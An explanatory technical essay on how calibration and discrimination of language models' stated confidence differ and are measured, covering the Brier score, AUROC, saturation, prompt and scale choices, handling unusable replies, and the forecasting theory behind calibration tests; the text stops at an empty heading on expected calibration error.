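# Calibration and discrimination as separate properties of the confidence that language models state

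## Two questions to ask of a stated probability

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a probability that a language model writes in its reply, such as "90%" next to the answer to a trivia question or "35%" for the chance that a government falls before March. People would like to accept answers with high numbers and check the rest, or to weigh a risk as they would with a forecast of rain. Whether they can depends on two properties. Stated confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, claims given 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. It *discriminates* if true claims get higher numbers than false ones. A model can do perfectly on one and fail completely on the other.

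A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring likelier tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, each of which researchers call a sample. To get a stated confidence, researchers ask for one in the prompt. In an example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is asked for 952 minus 55 and answers 897 with a confidence of 61%. The model generates the 61% as text, in the same way as the answer. Almost any model can produce such a number when asked, but there is no guarantee that the number is informative.

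Researchers usually compare stated confidence with two other signals. *Token probabilities* are the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens of its answer. *Agreement among repeated answers* is the share of sampled answers to a question that match, so seven matching answers out of ten give 70%. Asking the model to state its confidence is appealing largely because many commercial services hide token probabilities, and measuring agreement requires the model to answer each question several times.

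### Outcomes, base rates and the Brier score

Scoring requires a set of n cases whose truth we can check. Case i has a stated probability pᵢ, between 0 and 1, and an *outcome* yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer was right or the event happened and 0 if not. The *base rate* is the share of cases whose outcome is 1. When a model is answering questions, the base rate is its accuracy.

Perfect calibration means that, for every value p that the model uses,

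Pr(outcome = 1 | stated confidence = p) = p.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the probabilities a model states. Halving all of them would leave its discrimination unchanged but could make its calibration much worse.

The usual summary score is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A model that gives 90% to an answer adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and 50% on every case earns exactly 0.25 whatever happens. The squaring has a useful consequence. If the true chance of outcome 1 is q and the forecaster writes p, the expected score is

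q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% can't expect to score better by stating any other number. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them a model has. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to separate their contributions to the score.

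### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in half of its answers and 85% in the other half.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| B | 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 85% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

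Model A is perfectly calibrated because it stated 60% confidence in every answer and 60 of its 100 answers were right. But the confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Someone with time to check 50 answers would have to pick them at random and would catch about 20 of the 40 mistakes.

Model B is overconfident, since its stated probabilities are higher than its accuracy. Its answers at 95% are right nearly that often, but those at 85% are right less than a third of the time. The person with time for 50 checks would still do far better with Model B, because 35 of its 40 mistakes are among the answers at 85%.

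Model A, however, is more useful to a user who needs the value itself. Suppose an answer is worth acting on only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. All of Model B's stated probabilities are at least 80%, so the user acts on all 100 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. Model A's are all below 80%, so the user acts on none. The user misses 60 right answers, but this is the correct decision when the user knows only that each answer has a 60% chance of being right.

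Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A user who has seen Model B's record can read its 95% as 90% and its 85% as 30%. The numbers are then calibrated and still separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Model A gives every answer 60%, so replacing that figure with another still wouldn't distinguish one answer from another.

Model A does provide one piece of information, the base rate, which isn't always easy to know. The psychologist J. Frank Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gave the example of a layperson and an experienced banker who each assign one fixed probability of default to every personal loan. The layperson will probably be far off, while the banker will be close. A constant's accuracy also depends on how closely the new questions match the ones used to set it. Lin and colleagues set a constant from GPT-3's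 record on addition and subtraction, then applied it to two sets of new arithmetic problems. On multiplication and division, the constant missed GPT-3's actual accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, while the confidence they had trained GPT-3 to state missed by an average of 19.0. On questions with several correct answers, which were much easier for GPT-3, the constant missed by 31.1 points and the stated confidence by 16.4.

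Real models come close to Model A. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school arithmetic problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration looks excellent, with a gap of 6.4 points between confidence and accuracy, only because it is good at arithmetic. Since its confidence is the same for every answer, readers can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. Two recent papers on training models to state confidence, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), warn about this kind of model when they define their measures of calibration.

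*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the base rate. But agreement was about twice as good at separating the questions into groups with different success rates, and it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A ranking by calibration error can therefore be the reverse of a ranking by usefulness. The models were small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they chose among five verbal labels that were then converted into probabilities, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

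Larger commercial models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 four-option questions and found Brier scores from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

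ConfidenceBench treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on discrimination. In its results, Claude Opus 4.6 discriminated well, because its stated confidence spread over the whole range and its answers were right more often as that confidence rose. But in all four categories of question, its confidence was lower on average than its accuracy. It got one of the two best scores in the test despite having a mild form of Model B's fault, in the opposite direction.

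### From rain forecasts to language models

The distinction comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), while working at the US Weather Bureau. His version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. He tried it on ten actual forecasts, covering three occasions with rain and seven without. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who had forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42.

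Brier also compared 85 forecasts with what followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when the chance was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Model B shows the same pattern, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are", since it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%. By 1982, when Yates reviewed the methods for splitting the score into parts, psychologists were also studying the subject. Yates thought they were concentrating on calibration, perhaps at the expense of things that mattered more.

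Researchers began asking the same questions about language models in the early 2020s. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each labelled with the model's success rate on that type of problem. To their knowledge, it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used token probabilities instead in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format, and they reported discrimination separately, with a measure they described as "indifferent to calibration".

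The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant tends to spoil the calibration of its token probabilities, which made stated probabilities a more attractive alternative. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated with how often the same models repeated an answer over ten samples. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated, often with half the error. The team acknowledged in a footnote that calibration is an incomplete measure, because a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% confidence has no calibration error.

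Xiong and colleagues then scored both calibration and discrimination, treating them as "two orthogonal tasks", meaning that they are independent. Most of the confidence values the models stated were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 did best of the models tested, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 62.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%.

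Later results on newer models have superseded the scores in these papers, and some of the findings have turned out to depend on the set-up. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 openly available models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal and stated numbers the worst, which looks like the reverse of what Tian and colleagues had found. The two results can probably both be right, because Tian's team asked open questions and estimated the models' probabilities from samples. When Terranova's team removed the answer options, token probabilities did worse than confidence that the models expressed in words.

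Recent models still mostly state a few high confidence values. Wang and colleagues drew ten replies per question from three recent open models, and fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 50%. Wrong answers mostly had high stated confidence too. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that includes the Brier score. Its calibration error fell during training, but its discrimination did not improve.

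## Asking a model for a probability and recording the answer

To score a model's stated confidence, a researcher must first write a prompt that asks for it, choose a scale, and write a program that extracts the number from the reply. Each of these choices can change the data.

### What the number is about

A model can state the probability that its own answer is right, as in a trivia quiz, or the probability of an event in the world, such as a government falling before March. An event has the same outcome for every forecaster, but whether an answer is right depends on the model that gave it. If one model gets 60% of a quiz right and another gets 90%, and both state 90% for every answer, the first is badly overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated.

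Yes-or-no questions make it easy to confuse a model's confidence in its answer with the probability of the event. Suppose someone asks whether the government will fall and the model replies "No, 80%". If 80% is its confidence in the answer "no", the probability that the government will fall is 20%, and a program that records 80% has the forecast backwards. The prompt should therefore name the quantity it asks for and state which end of the scale means more likely. When Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked models to put numbers on probability words, some models in early tests used higher numbers for less likely events. The team then stated in the prompt that a higher number means more likely.

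The number a model states may not measure what the prompt asks for, even when the request is clear. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the stated confidence predicted correctness and how well it predicted this choice. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a random right answer got a higher number than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC of numerical confidence was typically 0.20 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02.

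One possible explanation is that the model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is low. Its confidence would then predict withholding very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect partly the model's tendency to give an answer rather than withhold it, and not only how likely the answer is to be correct.

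### Before or after answering

A model can state its confidence before it works on a question or after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence stated beforehand is the probability that the model will solve the question, taken over all the answers it might produce, while confidence stated afterwards is the probability that the particular answer it gave is right.

Suppose a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, the best probability it can state is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on a single attempt. After the attempt, the model can also use its working and its answer. If it could recognise its own mistakes, it would state nearly 100% after each correct attempt and nearly 0% after each incorrect one, and its Brier score would be close to zero. A worse score for the estimate made beforehand therefore doesn't show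 that it was a bad estimate. A fairer test compares that estimate with the share of correct answers over several attempts, which is the target Finlay's team used in training.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the probability a model states before attempting a question with the one it states after seeing its answer. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The first prompt showed the question and asked the model for its chance of solving it, without attempting a solution. The second asked for the solution. The third showed the question with the model's answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

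| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

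On mathematics, the probabilities Claude stated before trying the problems were useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but those it stated afterwards were fairly good. On logic puzzles, its discrimination and calibration were both worse after it had answered. GPT-5.4's calibration error on logic puzzles fell by two fifths after it had answered, while its discrimination hardly changed, which shows that the two properties can change separately.

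The gain on mathematics may be partly an artefact of Kale's 450-token cap on replies, which is short for a worked solution to a hard problem. Some solutions probably broke off before reaching a result, and an unfinished answer is easy to recognise as wrong.

Seeing its answer also helps a model less with some mistakes than with others. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type, and those containing invented facts had the highest average confidence both before the model answered (84%) and after (76%). Still, if the model is going to answer anyway, it is usually better to ask for its confidence afterward. Asking beforehand is useful for decisions such as whether to search for information or pass the question to a stronger model.

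### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Most researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether that is a good scale to use. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an integer on a scale from no confidence at all to absolute certainty. Only the numbers at the two ends of the scale changed between conditions.

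On the 0–100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Between 89% and 97% of replies were multiples of five. For two of the open models, Dai and Wang also examined the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible numbers before it wrote one. Multiples of five had 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. On a 0–20 scale, these shares dropped to 67% and 70%. Multiples of five make up about the same fraction of both scales (21 of 101 values and 5 of 21), so the drop means that the models spread their replies more evenly.

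The shorter scale loses almost no precision, because one step on it equals five points out of 100 and the models rarely used finer steps. It also improved discrimination slightly. Dai and Wang measured discrimination with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that is zero when confidence carries no information about correctness and grows as confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers move further apart. With a seventh model added for this comparison, average meta-d′ rose from 1.51 on the 0–100 scale to 1.59 on the 0–20 scale, with an increase in every model. Calibration error also fell, by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models.

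Scales of 0–5 and 0–10 did worse than 0–20, but that comparison is less secure. To compute meta-d′, Dai and Wang split confidence into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. On the two coarsest scales, only the top value lies above either cut, so the position of the cut could explain some of their lower scores.

Tests on unusual scales suggest that models have strong habits about which numbers to write as their confidence, and that instructions only partly override these habits. On a scale from 60 to 100, a reply of 90 is only three quarters of the way up, but the models still wrote numbers near 100, and discrimination fell in all six (in GPT-5.2, from 1.84 to 1.38). On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of replies were still multiples of five, and between 9% and 21% were clearly outside the range.

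### Saturation

Saturation means that a model's stated confidence falls mostly on a few high values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 in 68% of Dai and Wang's cases and was right in only 79% of those. Small models can be more extreme. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions. On average, 92% of the usable numbers were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a number below 50.

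Saturation limits discrimination because two answers with the same number are tied. A wrong answer that gets the highest value in use can at best tie with a right answer, so it earns at most half a point in the AUROC. If a share *b* of the wrong answers sits at that value, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − b/2.

When 90% of wrong answers get the highest possible confidence, the AUROC can't exceed 0.55, however well the model scores the rest. Recalibration won't help, since it gives tied answers the same new number. Saturation also makes training harder. Wang and colleagues point out that wrong answers so rarely get low numbers that training has few examples to reward.

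A model may well contain better information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence reflects. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions. That stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701 on the same questions.

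A model that states only a few distinct confidence values can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example of two models with the same accuracy, Model B used only two values and had an AUROC of 0.81, because most of its right answers were at one value and most of its wrong answers were at the other. Dai and Wang's six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 on the 0–100 scale, even though the values they stated fell in a narrow range.

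When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, the user has few cutoffs to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open model Qwen3-32B label texts from four datasets. It used between 8 and 12 distinct confidence values per dataset. On film reviews, which it labeled as positive or negative, more than half of its confidence values were exactly 95. A user who discarded the least confident 23.6% of those labels would have 97.9% accuracy in the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to discard 39.7%, because the model used no confidence value between those two cutoffs.

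The team's remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has computed a probability for every possible first digit and then for every possible second digit. Instead of taking the written digits at face value, one can average over the alternatives:

confidence = 10 × Σ d · P(first digit = d) + Σ d · P(second digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The result is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation, because the model computes the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit that it actually wrote.

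Averaging produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per dataset. On the film reviews, the user could now reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and calibration error stayed the same. Most of the new values were fine gradations that did little to separate right labels from wrong ones. In the same test, asking the model for its two best guesses with a probability for each gave an AUROC of 0.689, even though those numbers were clustered just as tightly. Averaging also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on services that don't provide them.

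### Words and whole distributions

Asking for words instead of numbers may avoid models' strong habits with numerals, but the evidence is mixed. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model expressed certainty in 80% of the cases where it should have been uncertain when it had to use a numerical scale, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 14% when it could express its confidence in words. Kumaran compared a scale of ten verbal labels with a 0–100 scale for the same answers and found little difference in discrimination. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 with labels and from 0.51 to 0.68 with numbers. Using words may therefore make a model less likely to claim certainty without making it much better at identifying its mistakes.

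Prompts that ask for verbal labels can also fail badly. When Cacioli tried ten labels on the seven small models, five of the models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. With the numerical prompt, the models had answered 59% to 76% correctly. The prompt with labels asked the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" and, unlike the numerical one, didn't mention answering a question, so many models probably returned only a label. The fault lies in this particular prompt, and a study that looked only at confidence could easily have missed it.

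A study that records confidence in words has to convert them into numbers before scoring, and the choice of numbers affects the calibration. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability eleven expressions stood for. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but they disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51% against 37% in studies of people. They also tended to give "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. A study that takes its conversion table from research on people may therefore misread a model's words. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and wording of the request and found that a model's numbers for the same question can also change with the format.

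Researchers can also ask for the probabilities of several answers at once. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, told models to list all the possible answers and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For open questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover any answers missing from it. The answer with the highest probability counted as the model's choice. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's Brier score improved from 0.263 with a single number to 0.163 with a distribution, and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760. Asking for two guesses gave results in between, but that format allows probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

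The other three models in the main comparison also improved, though more in calibration than in discrimination. Qwen3-4B's calibration error on multiple-choice questions halved, from 0.425 to 0.202, while its AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670. This makes sense because a model that has to divide 100% among the answers can't easily put 95% on everything. Removing the "none of the above" option worsened this small model's Brier score on open questions from 0.333 to 0.476, probably because the model then had to divide all of the probability among the few answers it could list.

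### Replies without a usable number

Some replies contain no number, or several, or one outside the scale. In a pilot, Dai and Wang found that when the prompt didn't require an integer, about 8% of replies had a range such as "85–90" or a number with decimals. Most researchers leave unusable replies out of the scores, which does little harm if such replies are rare and random.

The wording of a question can affect whether a program can read a confidence from the model's reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models on five sets of 500 questions, varying the wording of the question prompt but keeping the follow-up request for a number between 0 and 1 the same. With one wording, the program could read a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on film reviews. With three other wordings, it could read at least 94%. The problematic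 wording did poorly on all five sets, with rates between 0.2% and 42%. Averaging over the wordings would have hidden this, because the average is 60% to 70%, which looks acceptable.

The set-up may have caused part of the problem. The program allowed eight tokens for the number, so a model that began with a polite sentence would have reached the limit before giving it. On the two sets of reasoning questions, the troublesome wording also told the model to answer with only a letter, and the model may have kept doing so. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead, the rate rose to 32% on film reviews and from 21% to 78% on one set of science questions.

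Dropping unusable replies biases the results when their rate differs between right and wrong answers. In Cacioli's test of seven small models, the program failed to read the confidence for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers were right, those rates would leave about 49 right and 36 wrong answers to score, and measured accuracy would be 57.5% instead of 60%. A model that always stated 95% would then look 2.5 points more overconfident than it is.

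The bias is worse in comparisons between models that fail at different rates. In Cacioli's training study, the original Gemma model gave usable replies to all 498 questions in a general-knowledge test. After training on suitable confidence targets it gave 470, and a control version, trained on the same targets in shuffled order, gave 66. The control's accuracy was 56%, against 54% for the original, but that figure covers only the 66 usable replies, 37 of which were right. The other 432 could have been all right or all wrong, so on these figures alone, the control's true accuracy could be anything from 7% to 94%. Cacioli acknowledges that the control's low rate of usable replies prevents a fully controlled comparison.

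A better practice is to report the share of usable replies for each combination of model and prompt, and to compare models on the cases where all of them gave a usable number. Those cases may be unusually easy, so it also helps to score every case again with a fixed value, such as 50%, in place of each missing number. If the ranking of the models changes, the result depends on how missing replies are handled. Replies outside the scale also need a rule, because cutting a reply of 85 down to 38 on the 3–38 scale would record it as certainty.

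The program that marks the answers can also make mistakes. Karmakar and Chatterjee at first counted an answer as right only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, five models scored between 10% and 20% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Searching the same replies for a standalone letter raised the scores to between 47% and 71%. Under the first rule, any reasonable stated confidence would have looked far too high.

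### What to record for each case

Anyone who keeps the following can rescore the data later under different rules:

- the question, and what has to be true for the outcome to be 1 (for an event, also the date of the forecast and the deadline)
- the complete prompt, including any general instructions that came before the question
- whether the model gave the number before or after answering, and in the same reply or a separate one
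- the scale, the meaning of its two ends, and the conversion table if the model used words
- the exact version of the model, the sampling settings and the limit on the length of the reply
- the full text of the reply, along with the token probabilities for the number if the service provides them
- the answer and the number that the program extracted, both as written and as converted to a probability
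- the reason for any failure: no number, several numbers, a number off the scale, a refusal, or a reply that broke off
- the outcome, and the rule or person that decided it

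## Measuring calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a standard definition of calibration. For a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day, forever, the *empirical calibration curve* plots the long-run frequency of rain against the stated probability. Its height at 30%, for example, is the long-run share of rainy days among those on which the forecast was close to 30%. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal, where the frequency of rain equals the stated probability.

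Every record is finite, so in practice the curve is an estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand cases. The curve from an endless record is still useful, because it shows how much even perfect calibration could prove about a forecaster.

### What a coherent forecaster expects

Dawid's theorem is about *coherent* forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. No set of bets that they consider fair can guarantee them a loss. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next.

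Someone now picks a set of days for a test. They can use any rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of the day being considered, such as all days, Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30%. If the set grows without limit, the forecaster gives a probability of 1 that the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will converge.

A day's error is the outcome, scored 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. With a forecast of 30%, the forecaster expects an error of +0.7 with a chance of 30% and −0.3 with a chance of 70%, which averages to zero. The expected error is zero every day, whatever happened before, so the errors behave like winnings from a series of fair bets and tend to cancel out. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the average error over k days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), or half a percentage point after 10,000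 days.

The condition on choosing days is necessary because a tester who knew the outcomes could pick only dry days. The frequency of rain would then be zero, however good the forecasts were. Researchers can easily make this mistake with language models. If they classify questions as hard because the model got them wrong, the model will look overconfident on hard questions even if it is perfectly calibrated.

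The theorem describes what the forecaster believes, and the belief can be false. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects to be calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect a language model to be calibrated. A model's stated probabilities need not be coherent, and a model answering a list of questions usually doesn't find out whether one answer was right before it states its confidence in the next. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the forecaster regards them as independent. Many sets of questions don't meet that condition.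 For example, if twenty questions depend on the same election, one unexpected result can make all twenty forecasts inaccurate.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and over many days 80% of the maximums are above the temperatures named. An onlooker would conclude that the figures are too low. But a coherent forecaster has to attribute this to extraordinary luck, because under the forecaster's own probabilities each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, so it seems irrational for a forecaster to give zero probability to being miscalibrated.

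Dawid concluded that people should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical system's, and revise them when they don't match the record, even though this breaks the rules of coherence. *The calibration question* partly defends forecasters, arguing that they can reasonably blame some of a bad record on luck as long as they weigh that against the chance that their knowledge was inadequate. Dawid saw no dilemma for an actual statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Nobody thinks such a system is infallible, and its users can change or discard it when it fails, which is also true of a language model.

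### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid remarked that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated, just as Model A is in the example of two models with the same accuracy. The forecaster doesn't even need to know the frequency in advance. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, and starts with all values of that chance equally likely. If r of the first n days were rainy, the forecast for the next day is

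(r + 1) / (n + 2).

If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, these forecasts settle near 30% and pass the test, whether or not the forecaster's assumption is true.

But suppose that rain tends to persist, with rain on 60% of the days after a rainy day and 17% of the days after a dry one. The overall frequency is still 30%, which matches the forecast. Yet the forecast is 30 points too low on days after rain and 13 points too high on days after dry weather. A tester who selected only the days after rain would find the 30-point error. The selection is fair because the forecaster also knew the previous day's weather.

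Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider weather that alternates between dry and rainy days. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, and so are forecasts of 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one. Forecasts of 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy ones are far more useful than a constant 50%, but they are not calibrated, because it never rains after the 10% forecasts and always rains after the 90% ones.

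Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but left the question open. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any method of forecasting, one can invent weather in which each day's chance of rain depends on the forecast and differs from it. Belot (2013) gives a simple example in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, where it snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and stays clear otherwise, so the forecasts are always miscalibrated.

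Belot also proved that, in one mathematical sense, most sequences defeat any given method. A game illustrates this. Two players take turns adding days to a weather record, as many as they like each time. One wants the method to be calibrated on the finished record, and the other wants it to be miscalibrated. The second player can always win by adding enough days on each turn to push the observed frequencies away from the forecasts again. In another sense such records are extremely rare, since a coherent forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. The practical worry seems small because the weather and the answers to quiz questions don't react to forecasts, although a bank run might.

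In their earlier paper *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather. Nature can prevent any forecaster who doesn't randomise from being calibrated. But a forecaster who picks probabilities partly at random, using the right method, is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of weather, even without knowing any meteorology.

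The proof first limits the forecasts to a grid, such as whole percentages. If Nature had to announce in advance the chances with which it will pick each possible sequence, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain for the next day, round it to the grid and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference who reveals a strategy first when one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does just as well against any sequence, without the announcement. This doesn't contradict Oakes, because Nature now has to choose each day's weather before seeing the number the forecaster draws at random.

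Adding more selections of days, such as those after two dry days, doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra report that a randomised method can pass every check of this type that a computer could carry out. Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if a test ends after a set number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true chances will almost always pass it, then someone who knows nothing about the subject can almost always pass it too. A good calibration record therefore can't prove by itself that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

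Sandroni's result applies to judging one forecaster alone, but two forecasters can often be compared. A proper score, such as the Brier score, shows which of them did better on the same events. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test that checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated on the days when the other gave a particular number. Someone who always forecasts 50% would fail it on the days when a well-informed rival forecast 90%.

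An ignorant forecaster may also need an enormous amount of computation to pass a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a simple test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and many encryption schemes rely on that being difficult.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both stay calibrated on every selection that a computer could make, their forecasts must eventually agree. The result does not apply to the randomised method, because its forecasts depend partly on chance. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Dawid proposed judging theories that state probabilities as the philosopher Karl Popper judged scientific theories, by trying to refute them. Calibration tests suit this approach because a clear failure shows that something is wrong with the forecasts, while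 a pass shows much less.

Randomised methods require the outcome of every prediction and may take a very long time to work, so they are unlikely to be the reason a language model is calibrated. It is more likely that the model, like Model A, states the same confidence every time, close to the base rate.

### Expected calibration error

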